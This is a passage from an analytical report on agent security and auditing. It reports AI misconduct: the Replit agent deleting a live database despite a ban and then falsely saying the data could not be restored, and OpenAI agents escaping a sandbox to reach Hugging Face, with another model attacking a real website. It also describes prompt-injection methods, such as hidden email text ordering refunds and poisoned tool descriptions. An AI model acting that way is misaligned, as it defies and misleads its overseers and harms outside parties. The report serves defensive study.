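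The shop could also store a digital fingerprint of the descriptions it approved and disconnect the server if they change. The July revision makes this easier, since a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections. The fingerprint would not reveal a change in the code behind the tool, because a remote server can change what it does with the data without changing the description. It would be safer if the shop's own code sent the courier only a tracking number. The hostile description might still influence the model, but the courier could not get order records through that tool.

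### Tokens, local servers and packages

In token passthrough, an MCP server calls another service with the token a client gave it. That service then logs the client, rather than the server, as the caller. Both the specification and the OWASP guide prohibit this. The server should obtain its own token for the other service.

Even a server with its own token can become a confused deputy. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues explain in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) that a server often checks tokens from its clients while holding tokens for a service such as Slack. If the server doesn't track which client belongs to which user, an attacker may be able to trick a user into opening a link that connects the user's Slack account to the attacker's client. Ordinary web security measures address most of this, such as having the login server send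 its codes only to addresses it has already approved.

A malicious local server package can read the user's files as soon as it runs, even if a model never calls its tools. In older package libraries, attackers have taken over maintainers' accounts and released malicious updates under trusted names. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) found that MCP registries, the public directories of servers, had no effective security review. Some server owners had also misread a template and published their own GitHub tokens, which could let a stranger take over their servers.

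The OWASP guide recommends isolating servers in containers. Users can also pin a package, which means installing one exact version and checking its contents against a known fingerprint. Pinning would block a malicious update, but it delays security fixes until someone approves the new version. The consent prompt for local servers offers less protection because few users can judge a package's code before they click "allow".

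### What the scans of public servers found

Hasan and colleagues published an early large scan in June 2025. According to Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), they analysed the code of 1,899 open-source servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. Several later studies covered more servers or tested live ones.

| Study | Sample | Method | Main result | Check for false positives |
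|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Connected to each and checked whether it required credentials | 40.55% had no authentication | One of 100 sampled entries was not really an MCP server |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 code repositories | Traced risky code, then attacked it through an agent | 106 previously unknown flaws | Confirmed every flaw with a working attack |
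| Padilla | 414 live remote servers | Ran up to 34 automated test modules, some of them active attacks | 68 reportable flaws | Reviewed high-confidence findings by hand |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers in the official registry | Searched for 31 patterns | 11.1% had a high-severity finding, or about 7.6% after correction | Checked 294 findings by hand; 44% were false |

Zhou and colleagues found that 41% of the servers in their sample had no authentication at all, although about 70% lacked OAuth. The 41% figure is a better estimate of how many remote servers are open to anyone than Padilla's finding, from a smaller sample, that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. Many of the servers Padilla counted may use another method, such as an API key. Padilla also excluded servers that responded to the first contact with an authentication error, which removed many well-protected servers from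 the sample.

Kraishan's scan gives a much lower figure, 6.8% after correction, for servers whose code exposes them to the network without proper access checks. That sample includes servers that run only on a user's own computer. The scan also reads code without contacting the server, so it can miss that an operator disabled the login during installation, or flag a server that a firewall protects.

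Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, mistakenly connected to the internet without authentication. Anyone who reached the server could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The flaw is now publicly listed as CVE-2025-61510. An attacker needed no prompt injection to exploit it, and an ordinary access test would have found it.

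Requiring OAuth doesn't guarantee security, because developers can implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use it and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Nearly all had flaws in dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself with the login server. The July revision keeps this feature only for compatibility with older systems. The tests required automatic registration, and the team had to drop 316 servers with strict company access controls, so the 119 servers are not a random sample. The result shows that these flaws are common, but not that every MCP server with OAuth has one.

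### How false positives change the picture

Kraishan manually checked 42 findings from each of seven types of weakness. For dependencies without a fixed version, 93% of the findings were real, compared with only 17% for command injection. Matching text patterns is an easy way to find a missing version number, but not a reliable way to tell whether an attacker's input reaches a system command.

After correction, the estimated share of servers with command injection fell from 1.06% to 0.18%, or about 26 servers. Kraishan's correction depends on one person's judgement of whether each finding was real, so the corrected figures are also approximate, but they are more useful than figures from scans that don't measure their false positives. Kraishan suggests that published MCP studies, including Li and Gao's, which counted 833 vulnerable servers across six registries, may differ partly because of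 how their scanners work.

Sun and colleagues avoid most false positives by attacking the code they flag. Their program finds a path from a tool's argument to a dangerous function, such as one that runs system commands. A language model then writes an ordinary-looking request and revises it until an agent calls the tool with a harmful value. In a comparison with two other scanners, the program had no false positives and missed 7.7% of the real flaws. The other scanners had false-positive rates of 24.6% and 43.1%, and each missed more than 60% of the real flaws. The program also found 106 flaws in public repositories, but this count can't be used to estimate the share of unsafe servers, because the program covers only three kinds of flaw and reports only those it can exploit.

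One of the 106 was in Bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a computer for its user. Its file-writing tool inserted the requested file path, unchecked, into a system command that ran with administrator rights. An attacker could therefore use a crafted path to run any command in the agent's container. Developers have long known to prevent this by checking the path and not building commands from untrusted text. The agent adds a new route for the attack, because an attacker can put the path in text that the model reads and passes to the tool.

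Official vulnerability counts are a poor substitute for these scans. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and kept 24 as genuine MCP flaws, partly because "MCP" also stands for other things. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) started with 116 and kept 35 that concerned open-source MCP servers. Sun and colleagues' project had received 67 CVE numbers by May 2026, more than the 59 records kept in these two searches combined. The number of known flaws therefore depends heavily on how hard researchers look.

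### Can a scan find a hostile description?

Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers. This is good evidence that crude attacks, with phrases like those in published demonstrations, are rare in the official registry. But the scanner could extract tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Finding none in that smaller sample is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.09%, not the 0.027% Kraishan reports. The hand-checked sample also contained no poisoned descriptions, so the scanner's miss rate is unknown.

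Padilla's automated tests flagged 47 of 414 servers for tool poisoning, but these findings should not be counted as confirmed attacks. The result does not necessarily contradict Kraishan's, because Padilla's category is broader and includes tools whose definitions change during a session.

Both scanners look partly for known phrases, and an attacker can reword an instruction as easily in a tool description as in an email. A malicious instruction can also look harmless. "Include the customer's recent orders so that we can find the parcel" could be a reasonable request from a courier or an attempt to collect data. Which it is depends on what the courier needs and what the shop has agreed to share, and neither is in the code.

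Tool results are even harder to scan, because many don't exist until the agent makes a call. A scan of the shop's email tool would find nothing wrong, although the tool delivers every hostile email to the model.

A scan can detect changes more easily than hostile intent. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the server's identifiers stayed the same but its meaning or destination changed. Most of these servers had a new short description in the registry, which is usually harmless. More seriously, 370 had a remote service that moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but MCP doesn't notify users who have already installed the server, so they could not tell a routine move from a takeover.

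*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports that 75.2% of servers never changed over 89 days. This is compatible with Kraishan's higher rate of change, which covers only servers with more than one version. Of all 21,643 servers in Kraishan's snapshot, about 21% had changed what they advertised. The 75.2% figure also includes many servers that joined the registry partway through and had less time to change.

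Neither study could track the tool descriptions that the model reads, because the registry doesn't store them. Padilla's live test did compare them, but only across 30 seconds or one tool call, so it would have missed a server that changed its tools a month later. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep every version of a tool's definition, which would let researchers measure such changes and users review them.

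Popularity, which buyers often rely on instead, is a weak guide to a server's security. In Kraishan's data, 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers had a high-severity finding, compared with 11.1% overall. The shop would learn more from checking whether the courier's server has changed its host without notice. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding, although this doesn't show that the changes caused the weaknesses.

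A vulnerability scan of the courier's server could satisfy SP 800-53's RA-5 without showing how the server's tool descriptions affect the shop's model. To test this, the shop could send the same 100 ordinary emails to a test copy of its agent with and without the courier's tools connected, then compare the tool calls. If connecting the tools made the agent look up orders that no customer had mentioned, the shop would have a reason to read the descriptions closely, even if every scanner had found no problem with them.

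## Incidents in systems already in use

Case reports start from a failure in a product people were using, and investigators then work out which safeguard was missing. A scan of MCP servers, by contrast, can find a weakness that nobody has ever exploited. Case reports are good evidence that a type of failure can happen outside a laboratory, but they can't show how often it happens.

### Five cases and the controls involved

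The last column of the table gives the SP 800-53 controls that most directly address each failure.

| Case | What the attacker or agent reached | Missing or failed safeguard | OWASP risk | Formal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Potentially a user's mail and files; no known victims | Filters did not stop hostile text from sending data out | ASI01, goal hijack | AC-4, information flow |
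| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | A public release of a coding assistant; no known damage | An access token had too many rights | ASI04, supply chain | AC-6, least privilege; CM-5, limits on who can make changes |
| Replit, July 2025 | A live business database | A ban on changes existed only as an instruction | ASI10, rogue agents | AC-6 and CM-5 |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face's production systems | Isolation and monitoring | ASI10, rogue agents | SC-7, boundary protection; SI-4, monitoring |
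| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Passwords and keys on machines that ran a malicious release | A master key was in a public code repository | ASI04, supply chain | IA-5, management of passwords and keys |

EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711, is the closest of the five to the shop's problem. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could email hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from the user's mail and files. When the user later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email together with confidential material and send some of the material out in a web address, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

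Copilot already had filters against injected instructions and outside links. An assessor could have accepted them as evidence for AC-4, which requires a system to enforce rules on where information may go. Only an attack test would have shown that the filters could fail together.

In the Amazon Q case, an outsider added a prompt to the public code of Amazon's coding assistant, and the company shipped it in an official update. The prompt told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon Web Services said that the outsider had used a token with overly broad permissions and that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. Restricting the token would have been an ordinary use of AC-6 and would have stopped the attack without requiring any knowledge of prompt injection.

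Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software. Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software companies, was building an application with it and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones automatically.

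Lemkin's ban and the shop's instruction about real and recent orders both worked only as long as the model followed them. Replit's repair enforced the rule in the system around the model. The agent's false statement about recovery also supports AIUC's advice to rely on execution records rather than an agent's own account.

The Hugging Face intrusion involved a much more capable system. OpenAI was running a security exercise in an isolated environment when its agents escaped and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions and that the campaign touched four accounts on four outside services.

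Security specialists disagree about how to describe the failure. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, the consultant Jen Waltz says the sandbox worked but the environment around it did not. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance sees "a sandbox with a hole, and a system that appears to have been unmonitored". An auditor could act on either description by testing the boundary and the monitoring separately. A vulnerability scan under RA-5 would probably have missed the previously unknown flaw that the agents used, so the monitoring required by SI-4 mattered more than usual.

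LiteLLM lets developers call many companies' models through one interface and can also manage an agent's access to tools. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the October compromise to a master key that somebody had put in a public repository in May. The exposed key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens and then to a malicious release on 21 October. According to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), the release contained malware that stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI services.

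This attack did not depend on a model misreading anything. If the shop had run the malicious release on the same machine as its MCP server, the attackers could have taken the payment key. The 200-euro limit would not have stopped them, because it is in the server's code and anyone with the key could contact the payment company directly. Pinning LiteLLM to an earlier version would have kept the malicious release out.

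SP 800-53 has a relevant control for every case in the table, but this is weaker evidence of the catalogue's usefulness than it seems. The catalogue has roughly a thousand controls and enhancements, so a reader who already knows what failed can nearly always find one that fits. A fairer test would be to have assessors examine the same systems as they were before the incidents, without knowing the outcomes, and count how many assessors reported each system's weakness.

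### When a failure counts as a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST, CISA and the NSA published on 16 October 2026, sorts incidents by who or what caused the agent to act. According to National Law Review, it defines an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

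"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to act. The agencies therefore treat actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed. If the white-text email makes the shop's agent pay 190 euros, the agent has followed an attacker's instruction. If the agent starts paying large numbers of refunds that nobody requested, that could be a control incident.

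OWASP's Top 10 for agents includes both situations, with the email under ASI01 and the unrequested refunds under ASI10. The difference affects what a company would report. A count of only control incidents would include Replit's deleted database and the Hugging Face intrusion but leave out EchoLeak and the Amazon Q prompt. It would also leave out LiteLLM's malicious release, because no agent caused it.

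NIST's other plans help explain the exclusion. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident in *AI Incident Management*, their slides for a NIST workshop in May. In an AI cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks the AI system, and the first example in the slides is prompt injection. In an AI-induced incident, the use or malfunction of the system causes harm. NIST planned separate work on each category, and the October practices cover only part of the second.

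MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. NIST is considering a Part A on attacks against AI and perhaps a Part B on misuse and malfunction, with no deadline for either. Companies can use other documents in the meantime. OWASP's incident response guide (2025) has sections on attacks against AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers. It was written when there was no widely accepted definition of an AI incident. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a sample procedure for detecting prompt injection.

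A definition based on cause is hard to use in the first hours of an incident. The shop's employees would see an unexplained refund in the payment log, but they could not tell whether hidden text, a misread email or the agent's own departure from its task caused it until they had examined the full prompt. Even repeating the run might not show the cause. In each case, the first response should be to stop refunds and save the records.

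Some tests also produced harm without an attacker or a disobedient agent. SC Media reports that in one exercise run by the testing company Irregular, an invented target had the same name as a real website. The environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site. The operator had asked for an attack on a target with that name, so whether the action was "uninstructed" is debatable. Raunak and Cihon's category of AI-induced incidents fits this case better, because it depends on the harm and not on whether the agent disobeyed.

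### What the October practices ask for

The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They draw on SP 800-61 and refer to the Cybersecurity Framework, so a company that uses NIST's documents can connect the practices to its existing work.

Many of the preparations the agencies recommend are familiar, including least privilege, a strict list of permitted network connections, and mechanisms for stopping an agent quickly. The agencies go further than most security guidance in advising operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also recommend canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. The shop could add an invented customer to its order database and raise an alarm whenever the agent looks her up, because no genuine email would require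 that lookup.

After an incident, the operator should preserve the logs, including tool calls that the system rejected, and check whether similar agents did the same thing. If a model helps with the investigation, a model from a different family should check its findings. Before restarting the agent, the operator should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, as in the retest of the shop's refund rule.

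Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect these voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. Their prediction is plausible, since contracts and insurance questionnaires need definitions from somewhere. They also note that keeping so many records may conflict with privacy duties. The shop's logs contain customers' addresses and complaints, so the shop would have to decide in advance how long to keep them and who may read them.

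### Outside victims and identity logs

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA particularly mentions "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but an organisation attacked by a stray agent may not train, test or deploy them.

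TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* makes this criticism. It counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the outside organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. The author is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, and so has a commercial interest in persuading possible victims to prepare.

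The practices list four layers to monitor: the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. The article's more technical objection is that this list omits the identity layer, which covers the accounts, tokens and access grants that an agent uses in other systems. If the shop's agent misbehaved, the payment company's log would show which key was used to request each refund. The agent could not alter that log, so it would be useful evidence even if the shop's own records were incomplete.

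Late notification makes these logs more important. The article reports that OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach of three companies. An organisation that deletes logs after 90 days would have had six days to save the oldest relevant records in the first case, and would already have lost them in the second.

The October document addresses part of the complaint. It tells operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations compromised only to reach another target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. This helps victims once the operator has noticed the incident, but gives little help to a victim who notices first and doesn't know whose agent it was.

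Other official guidance also fills part of the gap on identity. TechInformed reports that the Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and keeping a registry of approved agents. It also warns that logs may look legitimate even when an outsider has manipulated a trusted agent. The vendor's proposal has the same limit, so investigators need both the identity log and the text that went into the model.

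### Certified companies that were breached

The October compromise was LiteLLM's second of 2026. Blasting News' *LiteLLM abbandona Delve dopo l'attacco e le accuse di frode nelle certificazioni* (2026) reports that two releases in March also contained code that stole credentials. Soon afterwards, LiteLLM said it would stop using Delve, the company that had handled its security certifications, and renew them through a competitor, Vanta.

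Delve was facing accusations of fraud at the time. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, which draws on an article in the magazine *Inc.*, describes a whistleblower's allegations that Delve produced fraudulent audit reports and invented evidence of controls for hundreds of customers. Delve has disputed aspects of these claims. Blasting News reports that Delve's founder denied the accusations and offered all customers free checks. The connection between LiteLLM's certifications and Delve comes from Blasting News, the weaker of the two sources.

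Even if the allegations were true, they would not show that a false report led to the March attack. An honest auditor could have examined a sample of access records and missed the weakness, or the audit might not have covered the system that publishes releases. The breach does not show that the audit was fraudulent either, because attackers also break into companies with accurate reports.

The master key in the October compromise became public in May, about two months after LiteLLM announced the change of provider. A new provider can't prevent an employee from publishing a key, and a SOC 2 report whose test period ended in April would not cover the mistake. A customer would learn more by asking whether LiteLLM automatically searches its public code for keys and how quickly it cancels any it finds.

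Mondaq suggests scrutinising any claim of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations, in addition to asking the usual questions about scope, dates and independence. A retailer could apply the same scrutiny to its shop's agent. If a report lists no wrong refunds among 50,000 emails, the agent may work very well, but it is at least as likely that nobody checked for wrong ones.

In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in official updates from SolarWinds, which makes network management software. The company estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later sued, alleging that the company's public security statement had exaggerated its practices, including its use of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in 2025. Because the dispute was over the company's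 own statements, it is better evidence about the risk of relying on self-declarations than about the quality of audits.

Neither company's history shows whether certification reduces breaches. To find out, researchers would have to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones over the same period. They would also need to account for attackers' preference for widely used software, whose makers are more likely to need certificates.

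### Incidents that never become case reports

The published cases come from organisations that noticed a failure and disclosed it. SC Media reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which a model had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the activity. Without Anthropic's review, those incidents would probably never have entered a public database.

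The review is unusual because it gives the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. But the runs were security tests, many of which may have had no route to a real system, so the rate can't be applied to customer service agents. The count also includes only incidents that the reviewers recognised in the records.

Different companies can also report the same fault. Irregular said that its customers' separate disclosures came from the same problem in a single test scenario. Totals can also vary widely with the counting method. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 incidents in the developers' disclosures but estimates over 80 after adding other documented cases. In OWASP's incident collection, it is also hard to decide what counts as one event.

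Organisations may be poorly prepared to recognise an incident. At NIST's workshop in May, more than 400 people from government, industry and research discussed how they respond to AI failures. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants identified problems with monitoring, preserving evidence and controlling agents' accounts. Participants also warned that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can act through several services. They were well informed, but because they chose to attend, their accounts don't establish what share of organisations have these problems.

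Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised participants to list every account and key their AI systems use and to decide beforehand what they can shut off without stopping the business. For the shop, revoking the payment key would stop refunds while the agent kept answering questions about deliveries, but revoking the database login would stop nearly everything.

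The shop could also produce better evidence than most published cases provide. Each month, an employee could check 200 randomly chosen emails, including those where the agent paid nothing, against the courier's records and the payment log. The shop could then tell the retailers that use its agent how many cases it examined and how many failures it found.

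## Where an audited agent can still fail

The breaches at LiteLLM don't show whether anybody had audited the company properly. Suppose instead that the shop hires a competent and honest auditor and its agent passes, but a hostile email still gets the agent to issue a refund.

### A clean report and a 190-euro refund

The shop orders a SOC 2 Type 2 report on its agent for January to June. The agent still has its original design, with no cap on total refunds and no check of delivery status before it pays. The shop has also connected the courier's MCP server so the agent can track parcels. The auditor finds no exceptions, and the shop gives the report to the retailers that use the agent.

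A customer emails to say that his parcel never came, though it arrived a week ago. Hidden text in the email includes a claim that the courier has confirmed the loss and an instruction to refund 190 euros, and the agent pays the refund.

| Area | What the auditor saw | What happened in September |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | A named owner for each of the three credentials; an access review in April that confirmed all three; a test refund of 250 euros that the server held | The agent used its own account and stayed under 200 euros |
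| Logging | A log of every tool call, which the agent cannot alter; 25 logged refunds that matched the payment company's records | The log shows the refund with the right time, order and amount |
| Change management | A reviewer and a test result for all 14 code changes in the period | The server ran reviewed code |
| Supplier review | The model provider's SOC 2 report and the courier's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, both read and approved by the head of IT | Both documents were genuine, and neither supplier had a breach |

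Everything the auditor saw was true, despite the refund. The shop had a written control requiring approval for refunds above 200 euros, and the auditor tested it. The shop had no written control for checking whether a parcel was really missing, because that requirement appeared only in the agent's instructions. If next year's sample included this refund, the auditor would see an authorised account, an amount under the limit and a complete log entry. The auditor would have to compare the refund with the courier's delivery record to find the problem.

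### Five assumptions behind the evidence

To treat the report as evidence that the agent pays only the refunds it should, a retailer has to make five assumptions that the auditor did not test.

The retailer assumes that an authorised identity acts on its owner's intent, but the access evidence shows only that the genuine agent made the payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data a system may reach, from "action control", which governs, at the moment the system acts, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Apart from the 200-euro limit, the auditor looked only at access.

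This assumption can fail without an attacker. Anthropic's response to NIST's January 2026 request for information on agent security describes a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The agent deletes both groups, although the user meant only that person's emails from that month. NIST's incident response guide defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", and Anthropic says this agent arguably had such authority. The September refund probably meets the definition because the customer had no right to order it, but a refund that the agent paid after misreading an honest email might not.

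The auditor also tested each tool separately. This is enough only if the permitted actions are safe in any sequence. Anthropic describes an agent that cannot access the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters, which it is allowed to read. The shop's agent may both write notes and issue refunds, so it can write a poisoned note and then use it as evidence for a refund.

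Accountants guard against this with separation of duties, under which the person who records a claim does not also pay it. SP 800-53 covers this in control AC-5, but the wording refers to "duties of individuals", so an assessor would have to decide that an agent counts as an individual.

The change records can show that the September agent matches the tested system only if every change was recorded. Suppose the shop requests its model by a general name, and the provider switched that name to a newer version in August. The courier also reworded the description of its tracking tool, and the agent added thousands of entries to its notes. None of this changed the shop's code, so nobody opened a change request.

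Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, warn that an agent can outgrow its limits "without any explicit institutional decision". They would tie any assurance to one deployment, defined by its model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, environment, owner and date. The agent's notes are harder to include in such a definition because they change with every conversation. Most companies would treat the notes as data rather than configuration, even though they enter the prompt just as the instructions do.

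The retailer also assumes that a small sample reveals faults. A fault that occurs independently in 2% of runs, like the refunds that lacked an approver's name, has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of being absent from a sample of 25. The auditor would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. These figures assume that the auditor recognises the fault whenever it appears. If half of the wrong refunds look legitimate on paper, the chance of finding nothing in 25 runs rises to about 78%.

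A random sample of real cases is almost useless for finding hostile emails that succeed. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 emails a month, 20 of them are hostile, and 12% of those succeed. The shop would then make two or three wrong refunds a month, and a random sample of 25 emails would have about a 0.6% chance of including one. Sending hostile emails to a test copy of the agent would be a much better use of the auditor's time than reading more of the log.

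The log may be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers a log that the audited party writes. An agent that left an unauthorised action out of the log could produce the same log as an agent that took only authorised actions, so the log alone cannot rule out a violation. The shop's auditor matched 25 log entries to the payment company's records, which shows that those refunds took place. To find a payment missing from the log, the auditor would have to check whether each payment in the company's records appears in the log.

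Even an accurate log can lack the detail an auditor needs. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tested how well auditing software spots staged injections, and excluded 17 of 1,809 recorded steps because the record had too little detail to confirm the effect on a file. The excluded steps were under 1% of the total, but 14 of them were steps the software should have blocked.

More independent auditors would help with some faults more than others. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers a similar agent that handles invoices. In the strongest of its three audit designs, fixed checks always catch a duplicate invoice or a rewritten log, but the audit still catches an injection in a supplier's note only some of the time. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the designs, not from an experiment.

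Finally, the retailer may assume that the audit covers the model provider and third-party tools. The provider's SOC 2 report covers matters such as its staff and data centres, and the courier's certificate covers how it manages information security. Neither document shows how the model responds to white text or how the tracking tool's description affects the shop's prompt. Anthropic notes that a compromised tool can run harmful code and insert text into the model's context, and that traditional supply chain frameworks do not account for the text.

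| Assumption | Does community guidance name the problem? | Formal control that could cover it | Evidence an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authorised identity acts on its owner's intent | Yes, as ASI01 and ASI10 | AC-6, if the shop defines the task as paying refunds that are due | The email behind each refund and the courier's record |
| Permitted actions are safe in any order | Yes, OWASP recommends tracking all of an agent's actions in a session | AC-5, if "individuals" includes agents | Tests of whole sequences; total refunds per customer |
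| The system stays the same until a recorded change | Yes, OWASP calls for new tests after changes to the model, prompt or tools | CM-3 on change control and CM-8 on inventories, if they include model versions and tool descriptions | The model version, tool descriptions and notes in use at each refund |
| A small sample reveals faults | Yes, OWASP's red-teaming manual measures success over repeated attempts | CA-8, which requires attack tests but no particular number | Attempts and successes for each attacker goal; the payment company's full list |
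| The scope includes suppliers | Yes, as ASI04 | SA-9 on external services and SR-6 on supplier reviews | Attack results for the model version in use; past versions of tool descriptions |

OWASP's volunteers have already described all five problems. The formal controls could cover them too, but mostly only if assessors interpret the controls broadly, which they aren't required to do.

### Overlays, certificates or rules at run time

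NIST asked whether its existing documents need additions for agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Commenters disagreed more about where to focus the effort.

The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing catalogues. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, published by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, Wallsten and Lam (2026) summarise more than 80 comments and list Amazon, Microsoft, CSET and the Information Technology Industry Council among those who held this position. The case for overlays is strong because companies already have staff, evidence and auditors for SP 800-53. A few sentences in an overlay could settle every doubtful reading in the table, for instance by saying that AC-5 applies to agents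 and that CM-8 inventories must list model versions. With such an overlay, the shop's auditor would have asked why one agent both records and pays claims.

The main objection is that better-worded controls would not make anyone test the agent by attacking it. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI developers, grants that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and environment, but argues that the model and the software around it pose risks that traditional methods were not designed for. An overlay could also require attack tests, but NIST has not yet published a draft overlay for agents, and its overlays will be optional.

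BBB National Programs' *Comments in Response to RFI* recommends independent certification with periodic reassessment, and closer scrutiny of agents that can trigger consequential actions. The audit firm Schellman argues that AIUC-1 assesses how an agent behaves as well as what its designers intended. Both organisations earn money from certification.

Hsu and colleagues make a better argument for agent-specific certificates in a draft written for banks. Hsu formerly led the US agency that supervises national banks. An institution would state how autonomously its agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. Each part of that statement can be tested. At the highest level of autonomy, nobody approves actions in advance, so software has to block anything outside the limits. If the shop claimed this level, a tester could request a refund on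 a delivered parcel, and the claim would fail when the server paid. Failing a safety minimum blocks the profile even if the agent handles most complaints well, and a new model or tool can void the profile. Under this scheme, the shop would have failed in June and its retailers would have known.

The objection to certificates is that their value is still unknown. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser writes that new certifications "start as claims and earn credibility through cycles of scrutiny". Nobody seems to have compared losses from certified and uncertified agents. The cost of certification also matters more to a small shop than to a large software company. Wallsten and Lam warn that a standard can favour firms whose products already match it. They add that even a voluntary standard can become hard to refuse once courts, insurers and government buyers rely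 on it. However, they do not think the market is concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the rules.

The third proposal is to enforce policy on every action while the agent runs, and to record the result. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) because an agent can depart from its purpose even with valid credentials and legitimate permissions. It suggests "risk budgets" that limit an agent's total exposure over a long task, and a standard format for reporting near misses, including blocked attempts. Wallsten and Lam write that the Frontier Model Forum and the companies Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike also want at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model.

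This is the only one of the three that could have stopped the September refund by itself. A server rule that compared each claim with the courier's record would have rejected the payment regardless of the model version or what the notes contained. It would also have applied to every refund instead of a sample. OWASP's incident data cannot show whether injection is rare or well defended against, but researchers could begin to tell if companies reported blocked attempts. The Agent Control Standard could make such a rule portable between platforms.

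But a run-time rule covers only the cases its author thought of. The shop already had one, the 200-euro limit, and it worked perfectly in September. A company can also install good software for enforcing such rules and configure it badly. Microsoft's *NIST RFI* maps a software toolkit to the questions in NIST's request. Its ratings come from an automated search of the toolkit's files for words such as "identity" and "audit", and the page warns that this does not validate how the software behaves when it runs. Somebody still has to test that behavior by attacking the running system.

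People can also supervise an agent while it runs, though usually not by approving each step. Anthropic reports that experienced users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. It concludes that experienced users supervise the agent differently, not less. That may be true of programmers who watch the agent work, but nobody watches the shop's agent answer an email at three in the morning, so the shop depends on its rules.

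The shop could combine all three but should start with the server rule, because the other two would mainly show whether such a rule exists and works.

### Do most losses come from ordinary failures?

An auditor might reply that audits were never meant to prove a system secure, and that most losses from agents come from ordinary access failures, which existing controls address.

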